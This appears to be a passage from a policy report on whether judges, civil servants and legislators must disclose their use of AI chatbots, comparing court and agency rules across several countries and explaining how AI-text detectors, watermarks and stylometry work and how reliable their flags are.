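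The parties can't check a clerk for conflicts of interest if they don't know who worked on their case, so the court has to do it. Clerks must tell the judge about any financial or family interest in a case, and judges normally keep a clerk who has accepted a job at a law firm away from that firm's cases. In *Hall v. Small Business Administration* (1983), the magistrate's only clerk stayed on the case even though she had once belonged to the group of employees who were suing and had accepted a job with their lawyers before the ruling. The Fifth Circuit set the ruling aside without deciding whether she had influenced it.

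Civil servants' advice gets similar protection. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal documents that predate a decision and form part of the deliberation behind it, on the theory that people give franker advice if they don't expect it to be published. Agencies must still release factual passages that they can separate from the advice. The protection doesn't cover memos that an agency expressly adopts as its reasons, or records at least 25 years old. The act doesn't apply to Congress or the federal courts. The UK's act has a comparable exemption for policy-making, but officials must weigh it against the public interest in disclosure.

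### Outsiders

The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, on which most states have based their own rules, sets different rules for consulting court staff and outside legal experts in Rule 2.9. A judge may consult court staff in private, but must try to avoid receiving facts from outside the record and must still decide the case personally. An outside expert must be disinterested and give the advice in writing, and the judge must first tell the parties who the expert is and what the advice will cover. The parties can object and can respond to the advice. The rule also bars judges from investigating the facts of a case on their own, online or anywhere else.

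If the judge in the eviction case asks a housing-law professor what counts as a "reasonable time" for repairs, the tenant learns the professor's name and can respond to the advice, but the tenant isn't told when the judge asks a clerk the same question.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that advise the president or an agency and include at least one person from outside the government. Such a committee needs a charter and a balanced membership. It must announce its meetings, usually hold them in public, and make its minutes and papers available. The act exempts committees made up entirely of federal employees and single outsiders who advise an official.

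Lobbying registers contain less about the advice itself. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists report their clients, their income, the issues they worked on and which chamber or agency they contacted. They don't have to name the members they met or attach any draft bills they handed over. Since 2024, Germany has required lobbyists to upload their important position papers.

These laws are stricter about outsiders because outsiders may have interests of their own and the official has less control over them. The US Supreme Court considered a borderline case in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001). Lower courts had treated some consultants' memos as internal documents because the consultants worked much as employees do. The department wanted the same treatment for advice from Native American tribes on how to divide scarce water.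 The Court refused because the tribes were arguing for their own share at the expense of other users. It did not decide whether the lower courts were right about ordinary consultants.

### Where a chatbot fits

By the reasoning in *Klamath*, a chatbot looks more like staff, because it works on the judge's instructions and has no claim of its own in the dispute. But the checks that make a clerk's secrecy acceptable are missing. Nobody asks about a chatbot's financial interests before giving it a file, even though AI companies are often in court themselves. A judge could therefore use a defendant's own product to summarise the evidence against that defendant, although no court would let a clerk employed by the defendant work on the case.

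Whether a chatbot is more like a law book or an outside expert depends mostly on what the official asks it. A defender of private use could fairly compare a request to find a statute with reading a law book, which judges do without telling anyone. Asking whether seven weeks was too long on this tenant's evidence is closer to telephoning a law professor than to reading a textbook, because a textbook's author has not seen the file and the tenant can read the same textbook.

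It also depends on who runs the system. In April 2025 the courts of England and Wales announced that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was on every judge's official device. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* told judges that what they entered would stay secure and private if they were logged into their judicial accounts. That makes the tool more like staff with respect to confidentiality, but a company outside the courts still trains the model.

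The older disclosure laws weren't written for chatbots and cover them only incidentally. A chatbot is not an advisory committee, and it doesn't register as a lobbyist. Freedom-of-information law is more likely to help, because a chat log is a written record of official work. A records request exposed the Kingsland transcripts, and in 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used the UK's act to obtain questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT. A US agency could still try to withhold a log as part of its deliberations, and the US law doesn't cover federal judges' logs.

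### Quebec

Courts have started to write rules specifically for AI. Some of the most detailed are in the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which the chief judges of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed on 31 August 2026. The guidelines advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, weigh evidence or credibility, decide the outcome, or draft any part of a judgment's analysis.

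Judges may consider using AI for administrative work, for a chronology of facts they have already identified, for strictly descriptive summaries, and for finding information in a document they supply. They may also use it to correct or translate texts they have written, except draft judgments. This rule allows a judge to polish a speech with AI, but it does not allow the edit that turned "I am not persuaded that the message arrived" into "The message did not arrive".

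For summaries, the guidelines allow AI to help with descriptive selection, which means reporting what someone said or wrote and in what order. Only the judge may do normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible. This distinction is a serious attempt to solve the problem of page 87, but it is hard to apply because nobody can cut a 140-page file to two pages without deciding what matters. The guidelines also acknowledge that checking AI output may cancel out the time saved.

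Confidentiality narrows the permitted uses further. Judges should not enter identifiable data, such as the tenant's name, which would be on nearly every page of her file. They also should not enter draft judgments or notes on a current case. According to an optional checklist at the end, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories.

A Quebec judge who stays within these limits has no duty to tell the parties. Under the checklist, the judge need only consider whether the use would harm public confidence if it were disclosed. As a partial exception, similar to Rule 2.9, judges should not use AI to obtain outside information that could influence the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate that information.

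The guidelines are recommendations, although some of the wording is stricter. In CFJC Today's English translation, AI "must not be used" if it would have the effect of determining the outcome or formulating the reasons. The guidelines set no penalty, so a judge who ignored them would face only an appeal or the ordinary complaints process. The general law may be stricter. According to The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks*, when the Superior Court annulled Michel Jeanniot's arbitration award, Judge Martin Sheehan held that an arbitrator cannot delegate the decision to a third party, let alone to a language model. A judge probably has no more freedom to do so than an arbitrator.

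### United States courts

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, little more than a week after the errors in the New Jersey and Mississippi orders came to light. It never published the guidance, and the public knows the contents mainly from a letter to Senator Grassley in which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described them as general suggestions. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It also recommends that users be extremely cautious when using AI on novel legal questions and independently verify everything AI produces.

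The guidance recommends that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom, so a judge can follow it by considering the question and deciding to tell nobody. It also encourages individual courts to define which tasks their approved tools may be used for, so practice can differ between courts.

No successor had appeared by September 2026. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's 24-member AI task force, expected further proposals within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The task force had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. Some of the uses Thomas described are easy to defend, such as turning handwritten appeals into readable text. In his court, the Ninth Circuit, people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the previous year.

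State courts have moved faster. Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025) reported that New York's AI policy covers judges and staff on any device they use for court work. PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025) reported that at least four other states, including Illinois and California, have similar rules.

The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, is the most permissive of the policies described here. It allows judges, clerks, lawyers and litigants to use AI as long as they comply with legal and ethical standards. Under the policy, lawyers and litigants should not have to disclose AI use in their pleadings, and judges have no duty to disclose it either. Judges remain responsible for their decisions whatever technology they use. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* reported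 in June 2026 that the circuit court of Cook County, which includes Chicago, had not yet begun to offer guidance or resources to judges who wanted to experiment with AI.

California requires courts to label some AI-generated work but leaves judges to decide whether to disclose AI use in their rulings. Rule 10.430 of its court rules, adopted in July 2025, requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on it. The policy must forbid staff to enter confidential information into public systems, require them to check for errors and bias, and require a label on any work for the public that consists entirely of AI output, such as a leaflet on tenants' rights. The rule covers judges only when they are doing something other than judging. For their decisions, a separate advisory standard applies, under which a judge should consider whether to disclose AI used to create public content,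 such as an eviction order.

### England and Wales

The UK Judiciary's October 2025 guidance, which also advises against using AI for legal analysis, is still current. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued on 9 October, supplements it with guidance for the senior judges and administrators who decide which tools the courts adopt. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A steering group must assess new tools and uses before they go ahead.

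The statement restricts which tools judges may use more tightly than the guidance does. The guidance includes advice for judges who use public chatbots, such as switching off the chat history. The statement permits only approved tools that keep data in the UK and have web access disabled, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). The statement also requires the responsible judge to review and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

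Judges generally do not have to describe their preparatory work, and neither document changes that. An English tenant can read what kinds of tools judges may use and what the courts have tested, but the documents give her no right to know whether her own judge used one.

### Colombia and the European Union

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court required judges who use AI to disclose that they used it, how far, and where in the decision its results appear, so that the people affected can contest them. Judges must also verify what AI produces and may not let it replace their own reasoning. The court was reviewing Juan Manuel Padilla's ruling on an autistic child's treatment, and let it stand because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting ChatGPT. A ruling in which AI had taken the judge's place would violate due process, and the losing party could challenge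 it on that ground. The court ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, which the council adopted that December.

This rule would have helped the tenant more than any of the North American or English ones, provided the judge obeyed it. If the order had shown that a chatbot summarised the file, her lawyer could have checked whether the summary mentioned page 87.

Under the EU's AI Act, a court's duties depend on the kind of AI system it uses. The Act classes systems intended to help courts find and apply the law as high-risk, but it excludes administrative tools and can exclude systems that only do a narrow preparatory task. A court using a high-risk system must assign people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 26 requires anyone who uses such a system in decisions about people to tell those people about its use. Under Article 86, a person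 significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can demand an explanation of the system's role.

In principle, a European tenant would therefore learn about the system without having to ask, and could then question the court about it. But the word "intended" refers to the purpose the supplier gives the system, so a general chatbot that nobody markets to courts may not be high-risk. Article 25 can shift a supplier's duties onto someone who puts a general system to a high-risk use, but applying it to one judge typing questions into ChatGPT would be hard to justify.

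These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For systems of this kind, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest, so a tenant may not be able to rely on the duties yet.

### Legislatures and agencies

Politicians have even fewer obligations. In 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines that call for AI-assisted documents to be labelled with the tool and its version. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) quotes these guidelines alongside UK government advice to "clearly signpost" content created with generative AI. It notes that such guidance is usually voluntary and that official parliamentary texts rarely disclose AI use.

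Ramiro Rosário's colleagues in Porto Alegre would have learned from an AI-use label what he hid from them. The label would be less informative on a speech whose author had used a chatbot to find one statistic, unless it also explained what the tool had done.

Irish civil servants may use some AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or the media, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). This ban matters for accountability because parliamentary questions are one of the main ways ministers explain themselves, and a department that used a generated answer might not know the reasons for what it had said.

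US federal agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, note that the requirement exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses, often the ones outsiders most want to know about. Some of this secrecy makes sense, since a list of intelligence tools would be useful to an adversary, but the exemption covers the whole Defense Department, including its routine office work. Audits have also found inventories from other agencies to be incomplete or inaccurate.

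An inventory lists the ways an agency uses AI without identifying the individual decisions in which AI was used. A benefits claimant can learn from it that the agency summarises files with AI, but not whether it used AI to summarise hers.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must disclose, and to whom | Penalty in the rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec guidelines, 2026 | Judges | Nothing about permitted uses; outside information should go to the parties | None |
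| US federal guidance, 2025 | Judges and court staff | Nothing fixed; users consider whether to disclose and to whom | None described |
| England and Wales guidance, 2025 | Judges, clerks and other staff | Generally nothing to the parties | None |
| Illinois policy, 2025 | Judges, staff, lawyers and litigants | Nothing | None specific to judges |
| California rule and standard, 2025 | Courts, staff and judges | A public label on wholly AI-made work; judges consider disclosure | None specified |
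| Colombia, T-323 of 2024 | Judges | Use, extent and location, to the parties and the public | A decision made by AI is open to challenge |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Use, to the people affected; an explanation on request | Fines, but each country decides whether public bodies pay them |
| Inter-Parliamentary Union guidelines, 2024 | Parliaments, as advice | A label with the tool and version | None |
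| US agency inventories | Federal agencies, with defence and intelligence exempt | A public list of uses | None specified |

The Kerala High Court's policy has more force than most of these. It requires courts to record every use of AI and how someone verified the result, and judges or staff who break the policy risk disciplinary action. The courts keep these records, however, so the parties don't automatically see them.

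### What courts ask of lawyers

Courts have been much readier to regulate AI use by the people who appear before them than by their own staff. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* surveyed Canadian courts and found 21 with guidelines on AI for lawyers and litigants, but only three that reported having rules for law clerks. British Columbia's Court of Appeal, which has some of the most developed policies, bars clerks from using generative AI for judicial work except in limited circumstances.

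Canada's Federal Court requires parties to disclose their AI use but follows published principles for its own, according to Law360's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure*. It has promised not to make rulings with AI without first consulting the public. The public therefore learns the court's policy, whereas the other side in a case learns about AI use in a particular document.

In Quebec, the Tribunal administratif du travail, which hears employment cases, requires litigants to put a fixed statement at the top of any document partly generated by AI. *AI in the Courtroom* (Petit, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the Superior Court ordered a party to pay $5,000 over eight invented quotations. The province's judges face no equivalent disclosure requirement or fine.

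American judges regulate lawyers' use of AI mostly through rules for their own courtrooms. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes a growing number of standing orders on whether and how lawyers may use generative AI in their filings. Even without such an order, a lawyer vouches for a filing by signing it. According to the Administrative Office's letter to Grassley, a lawyer whose filing falls short can face sanctions under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, a referral to the state bar, or contempt of court. The letter lists no penalties for judges who misuse AI. Federal judges are subject to a misconduct process, but it excludes complaints that directly concern the merits of a ruling.

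In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge's order relied on cases that did not exist, and the husband's lawyer then cited more invented cases on appeal. The appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize the judge.

Treating lawyers and judges differently can be defended. Lawyers argue for one side and judges rely on what they file, so a declaration of AI use lets a busy court know to check the citations. Judges are supposed to be neutral, and they publish reasons that the losing side has good reason to scrutinize for errors. Fining judges for bad rulings would also threaten judicial independence, since a government could fine judges it disliked.

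An opponent can answer a lawyer's brief before the judge rules, but the losing side reads a judge's order only after it has legal force. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana, who helped write guidelines for judges, draws a similar contrast in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. Lawyers who make mistakes get sanctioned, he says, but "When judges do it, it becomes the law." Concern about judicial independence is a good reason not to fine judges, but a much weaker reason not to tell the parties that a model summarised the file.

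Judges also reasonably worry that disclosure would lead to disputes over their private thinking, which was the concern behind the 1941 *Morgan* ruling. Disclosing only that AI was used reveals little about what the judge thought, though losing parties would probably ask for more.

A further objection is that declarations can be too broad to be useful. UNC Law Library notes that many standing orders confuse AI in general with generative AI, so a lawyer might have to declare using an ordinary search engine. This objection applies equally to declarations by lawyers and by officials, and some authorities have accepted it for lawyers. Illinois does not ask lawyers to declare AI use. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) describes the October 2026 final report of England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts. The council concluded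 that lawyers need not declare AI help with written arguments as long as a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them.

The council took a different view of witnesses, recommending that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, because the evidence should be in their own words. It also recommended that expert witnesses disclose enough about their use of AI for the other side to test their evidence. Within days, an English judge had told experts to be open about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

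In this scheme, judges resemble lawyers when they decide a point of law, because an appeal court can check the decision for itself. They are more like witnesses when they decide whom to believe, because an appeal court then relies on the judge's impression of the person who testified.

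## How undisclosed use can be detected

Few officials must disclose when they use AI, so anyone who wants to know usually has to look for evidence. If the tenant's lawyer thinks the eviction order reads like a chatbot's work, that impression is weak evidence by itself. In most of the experiments that Suvanto and colleagues review, readers trying to tell AI-written text from human writing were right 50% to 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

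The lawyer could also run the order through an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Good detectors are much more accurate than most readers, and researchers have used them to measure how far AI-written text has spread through parliaments and ministries. But a detector result is much weaker evidence of what one judge did, so the lawyer would want the judge's chat log or a witness from the judge's chambers.

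### How detectors work

Many detectors are classifiers trained on large numbers of texts by people and by language models. They learn which features distinguish the two groups. Pangram, a commercial detector used in several recent studies, works this way. A classifier tends to do best on the kind of text it was trained on, so one trained on student essays may do badly on court orders.

Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and chatbots tend to choose likely ones. The detector runs the text through a model and checks how likely each word was, often with a measure called perplexity:

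*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the text's n words. The perplexity is 2 if every word had a probability of one half, and 20 if every word had a probability of one in twenty. A low score suggests that a model wrote the text.

People also write predictable sentences, though, sometimes because they have to. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes a test of seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students. The detectors wrongly labelled a large proportion of the essays as AI-written, and one flagged nearly 98%. They rarely made this mistake with native speakers, probably because the students used simpler vocabulary. A judge who writes in a second language might face the same problem, as might a housing court whose orders repeat standard phrases.

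A watermark is a hidden pattern that the developer builds into a model's output. In the best-known scheme, a secret key marks part of the vocabulary as "green" each time the model chooses a word, and the model slightly favours green words. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person writing without the key will use about 100 green words in a 200-word passage, with a standard deviation of about seven. A passage with 140 green words is more than five standard deviations above that average, and a count that high would occur by chance less than once in 100 million passages.

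A watermark could give much stronger proof than the other methods, but only if the company behind the model adds one. Paraphrasing or translating the text can remove it. Mikros cites evidence that watermarking can make a model's answers less truthful and helpful, which gives developers a reason to avoid it.

People can often evade the other kinds of detector. In one experiment that Mikros reports, replacing letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets made seven detectors no more accurate than chance. Few officials probably do this now, but more might if detection put their careers at risk.

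### Parliamentary texts in the UK and Sweden

Suvanto and colleagues built a classifier to detect AI-written text in UK written statements, which ministers use to inform Parliament without making a speech, and Swedish motions, in which members of parliament propose a measure. They took 1,400 statements from 2014 to 2020 and 1,400 motions from 2014 to mid-2021, before chatbots were widely available. They had Google's Gemini summarise each text and then, in a new session, write a full text from the summary alone, much as an aide might draft from a few key points. For the UK, half of the AI versions they used came from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

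The classifier looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Each one starts with a weight:

*weight = (uses in AI texts − uses in human texts) ÷ total uses*

A word that appears 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to correct the classifier's mistakes. To judge a new text, the classifier adds up the weights of all the words and pairs in it, plus a constant, and labels the text AI-written if the total is zero or more.

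This method is simple enough for an accused politician to check which words produced the flag. For example, "UK" counts as a sign of a human writer because the models preferred "United Kingdom". Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" in one AI-written sentence cut its score from 13.6 to 8.8. Also replacing several other words cut it to 2.94, which still counts as AI. The researchers got the score just below zero by asking Gemini to make the sentence sound more human, though the result was much shorter.

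The false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags, was 6.2% for UK paragraphs and 4.3% for Swedish ones. These rates are too high for checking long texts paragraph by paragraph. If each paragraph had an independent 6.2% chance of a false flag, the classifier would flag at least one paragraph in more than half of human-written statements with 12 paragraphs. For recent texts, the researchers therefore ignored short paragraphs and those with scores too close to zero, and they classified each text as a whole.

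| UK period | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Swedish session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
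| 2026 (to 29 April) | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 (to 13 April) | 6.47% | 9.43% |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the flags in each country's earliest period are almost certainly false positives. The classifier flagged only one whole text per country in those periods. In Sweden, the share of whole texts flagged later rose to more than 6%, an increase that false positives are very unlikely to explain.

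The evidence for a sudden rise in whole UK texts in 2026 is weaker. The data includes roughly 790 UK statements a year and the 2026 figure covers only four months, so 2.12% is probably about half a dozen statements. The UK paragraph figures are based on more flags, but they began to rise before ChatGPT could have had much effect, from 2.35% in 2021 to 3.51% in 2022. That may be chance, or ministers' language may have drifted from the older texts the classifier was trained on. That drift could continue, especially if people who read a lot of chatbot prose pick up its vocabulary. If the false positive rate has stayed at its 2021 level, about 13 percentage points of the 2026 paragraph figure reflect AI use.

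The two countries' figures are not directly comparable, because the classifier may be better at detecting AI text in one language than in the other. It also labels every text as either human or AI, although many are probably a mixture.

Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "Copilot", checked the matches by hand and found no text that disclosed AI use. They call the lack of disclosure an "egregious violation" of official guidelines, which is strong language for voluntary guidelines. It is also unclear who used AI without disclosing it. Civil servants usually draft ministers' statements, so a minister may not know that a chatbot wrote part of one.

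### Government documents in the US and China

Atkinson and O'Bryan applied Pangram to 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese sources, published in 2021, 2024, 2025 and early 2026. Pangram divides each document into sections and reports what fraction of the text it classifies as AI-written. The table shows the average for each source.

| Source | 2021 mean | 2026 mean | 95% interval for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
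| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper (commentary) | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
| News from DARPA, a US defence research agency | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |
| US Federal Register (documents mentioning AI) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
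| Chinese State Council instruments on AI | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Official Chinese commentary on AI policies | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Other Chinese ministries' documents on AI | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| White House science office news | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

Only the first four sources show a statistically significant signal in 2026, meaning that the interval excludes zero. DARPA's average is nearly as high, but it comes from only 13 documents. The White House office's interval is very narrow only because Pangram found no AI text in any of its five documents. With the sources weighted equally, the 2026 average was 0.07 for China (0.02 to 0.12) and 0.05 for the United States (0.01 to 0.11), so the study does not show that either government uses AI more.

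Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that AI writing in the US sample is concentrated in publications that come after policy work, such as write-ups of finished research, while in China it appears closer to policymaking. The claim about China is doubtful. The Cyberspace Administration does write binding rules, but the sample combines 11 sections of its website, including news and commentary, and the paper's heavily flagged example from 2026 is an article praising a policy. In both countries, Pangram found almost no AI writing in the sources nearest to binding decisions, the Federal Register and the State Council's instruments. Officials may use little AI to draft these documents, or the standard legal language may keep Pangram from detecting it.

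Pangram helped fund the study with a grant and stands to gain if its detector appears to uncover hidden AI use. Atkinson and O'Bryan say they chose the detector because independent evaluations rated it the best commercial option. The near-zero results for 2021 are also reassuring, because a detector that often mistook official prose for AI writing would have flagged those documents too. But Pangram has had little independent testing on Chinese text, and the three highest averages all come from Chinese sources. Repeating the study with a different detector would help more than adding documents. Atkinson and O'Bryan disclose that they used language models to help draft the paper.

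Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that regular monitoring of this kind could encourage officials to hide their use of AI. A small experiment suggests that a warning alone may not change much. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and told 12 of them that a detector would scan the result. Both groups mostly pasted in the chatbot's text. When other readers were asked which of two pieces a human had written, they chose the warned writer's 54% of the time. Unlike a judge, however, the participants had nothing to lose if the detector caught them.

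### How often a flag is right

The chance that a detector's flag is wrong depends on what share of the texts are AI-written, as well as on the detector's false positive rate.

Suppose a court issues 10,000 orders and AI wrote 500 of them (5%). A detector that catches 90% of AI texts flags 450 of those. If it also flags 1% of the 9,500 human-written orders, it adds 95 false flags, so 450 of its 545 flags are right, or about 83%. With a false positive rate of 5%, it adds 475 false flags, and only about 49% of its flags are right. In general,

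*chance that a flag is right = (c × b) ÷ (c × b + f × (1 − b))*

where b is the share of texts that are AI-written (the base rate), c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. With c at 90%, the results are:

| Share of texts that are AI-written | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 48% | 15% |
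| 5% | 98% | 83% | 49% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 96% | 82% |

Even the worst of these detectors could measure AI use across the whole court. At a 5% false positive rate it would flag 925 of the 10,000 orders, or 9.25%. A researcher who knew its error rates could correct for them:

*true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (c − f)*

This gives (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 5%, the correct answer. The researcher would not know which orders were AI-written but would know roughly how many. The researcher can estimate f for a particular kind of text from documents written before 2022. Even if the researcher does not know the error rates exactly, the trend is informative as long as they stay steady.

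This correction cannot help anyone accusing a single judge, because the accuser has only one flagged order and does not know how many of that court's orders are AI-written.

The best detectors now seem to have error rates far below 5%. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran Pangram on 800 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, filed in US federal courts between 2019 and 2022. It wrongly flagged one. At that rate, about 97% of flags would be right if 5% of the texts were AI-written. But one error in 800 is also consistent with a true error rate of about 0.7%, at which 87% of flags would be right. Even at one error in 800, a court system that issued 95,000 human-written orders a year would produce about 120 false flags, each of which could become a news story about a judge.

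### Accusing one official

Someone who wants to accuse an official can also choose which passage to test. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026), who says he never uses AI in his published work, describes how a reader accused him of using it based on a Pangram result. Pangram had labelled a section of about 300 words entirely AI-written, with high confidence. When deBoer entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, Pangram labelled it entirely human, also with high confidence. An opponent who tests each paragraph of a long judgment separately will often find one that is labelled AI-written, and can publish only that result.

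Several flags against the same judge are stronger evidence than one, but not by as much as it may seem, because a detector will repeatedly flag a judge's own writing by mistake if its style resembles a model's. Running the judge's opinions from before 2022 through the same detector can check for this. If it flags those too, the newer flags are very weak evidence of AI use.

Even when a detector correctly flags a text, it does not show how the official used AI. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a detector flagged a mathematics professor's newspaper article as partly AI-assisted, but she said she had used AI only to edit it. A detector could give the same result for a judge who has a chatbot polish a finished order as for one who has it choose the reasons. Mikros describes newer tools that try to tell whether a model was a text's author,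 editor or paraphraser. That would be more useful than a yes-or-no answer, but these tools still perform poorly on heavily edited text.

A detector result would also be hard to use in court. US federal judges must decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit, partly by considering the method's known error rate. Mikros doubts that current detectors meet this standard, especially when someone's liberty, livelihood or reputation is at stake. Government bodies are starting to use detectors anyway. Cole (2026) mentions in *Defense by ChatGPT* that the US Justice Department is using one called Pangram.

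Detectors suit researchers who want to follow AI use across a parliament or a court system over time. A flag on an individual official's text is at most a reason to look for other evidence. Atkinson and O'Bryan likewise warn against using their own method to make confident claims about single documents.

### When officials quote other people's text

Court opinions pose a further problem because judges quote and paraphrase the parties' filings, some of which are AI-written. Shah and Levy tested another 800 federal complaints from 2023 to early 2026. Pangram flagged 1.0% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The sample underrepresents people without lawyers, so the true share may be higher if they use AI more than lawyers do. Pangram gave the researchers access to its detector for this study as well.

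If a landlord's lawyer used a chatbot to write "the premises remained fundamentally habitable throughout the relevant period" and the judge repeated the sentence in the order, a detector might flag the judge for the lawyer's use of AI. Anyone testing an opinion should remove the quotations, then compare the rest with the filings, because judges sometimes copy without quotation marks, as the trial judge in *Cojocaru* did. The same applies to a minister's statement that repeats a company's press release.

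### Invented citations and earlier writing

Invented citations have exposed more judges than AI-text detectors have. A lawyer can look up every case an order cites in a few minutes, and software can do it faster. But checking citations catches only careless officials, and it misses a judge who adopts a chatbot's whole analysis and then verifies the citations.

An invented citation is also not conclusive proof of AI use by a judge, since it may come from a party's filing. When Judge Wingate issued an error-filled order in Mississippi, Ben Cooper, a law professor who studies AI, called such errors "the hallmark" of AI use in a judge's chambers. But he also said, "I can't prove it and I don't know that anyone can," according to News From The States. The AI use was proven only when the judge replied to Senator Grassley, and the tenant's lawyer could not expect a senator to help with an eviction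 case.

Another approach is to compare a text with the official's earlier writing. A common measure is Burrows's Delta, which starts by calculating how far each text's use of the most frequent words is from average, in standard deviations. If a judge's older opinions use "which" one standard deviation above average and a new order uses it half a standard deviation below average, the difference is 1.5. Delta is the average of these differences over all the words, ignoring their direction, and a high value suggests a different writer.

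The method works best for officials who write alone. Many judges' earlier opinions were partly written by their clerks, and earlier attempts to measure clerks' drafting from word counts produced unreliable scores for individual justices. A new clerk could also change a judge's style as much as a chatbot does. A chatbot can also imitate a writer if someone gives it samples. In experiments that Mikros reviews, GPT-4o's imitations of authors could still be distinguished from the originals using Delta, but that model is now old, and at least one newer model has come closer to human writing.

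Insiders can report things that no document shows, such as whether a judge opened the file before signing an order. But law clerks must keep their work confidential, and an aide who reports an employer may lose the job. An insider with a grudge may exaggerate, and no insider will see a judge use a chatbot alone at home.

### Chat logs and records requests

A chat log is usually better evidence than any of these, because it contains both the official's requests and the model's answers. Software can match copied bills to model bills published by interest groups, but a chatbot's draft normally exists only in the user's account, so investigators need the log to compare the draft with the official's text. That comparison can show copying more precisely than any detector could. According to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under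 public records laws* (2026), reporters used logs from Bellingham, Washington, to show that half of the mayor's letter supporting the Lummi Nation's grant came word for word from ChatGPT.

Outsiders can get these logs mainly through public-records requests. In the autumn of 2026, Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments for chatbot sessions involved in writing laws. Transformer reports that some governments refused, citing legal privileges, and that many were still searching when his article appeared in late November. A handful sent screenshots of a few sessions, and only Kingsland's city manager handed over a complete history.

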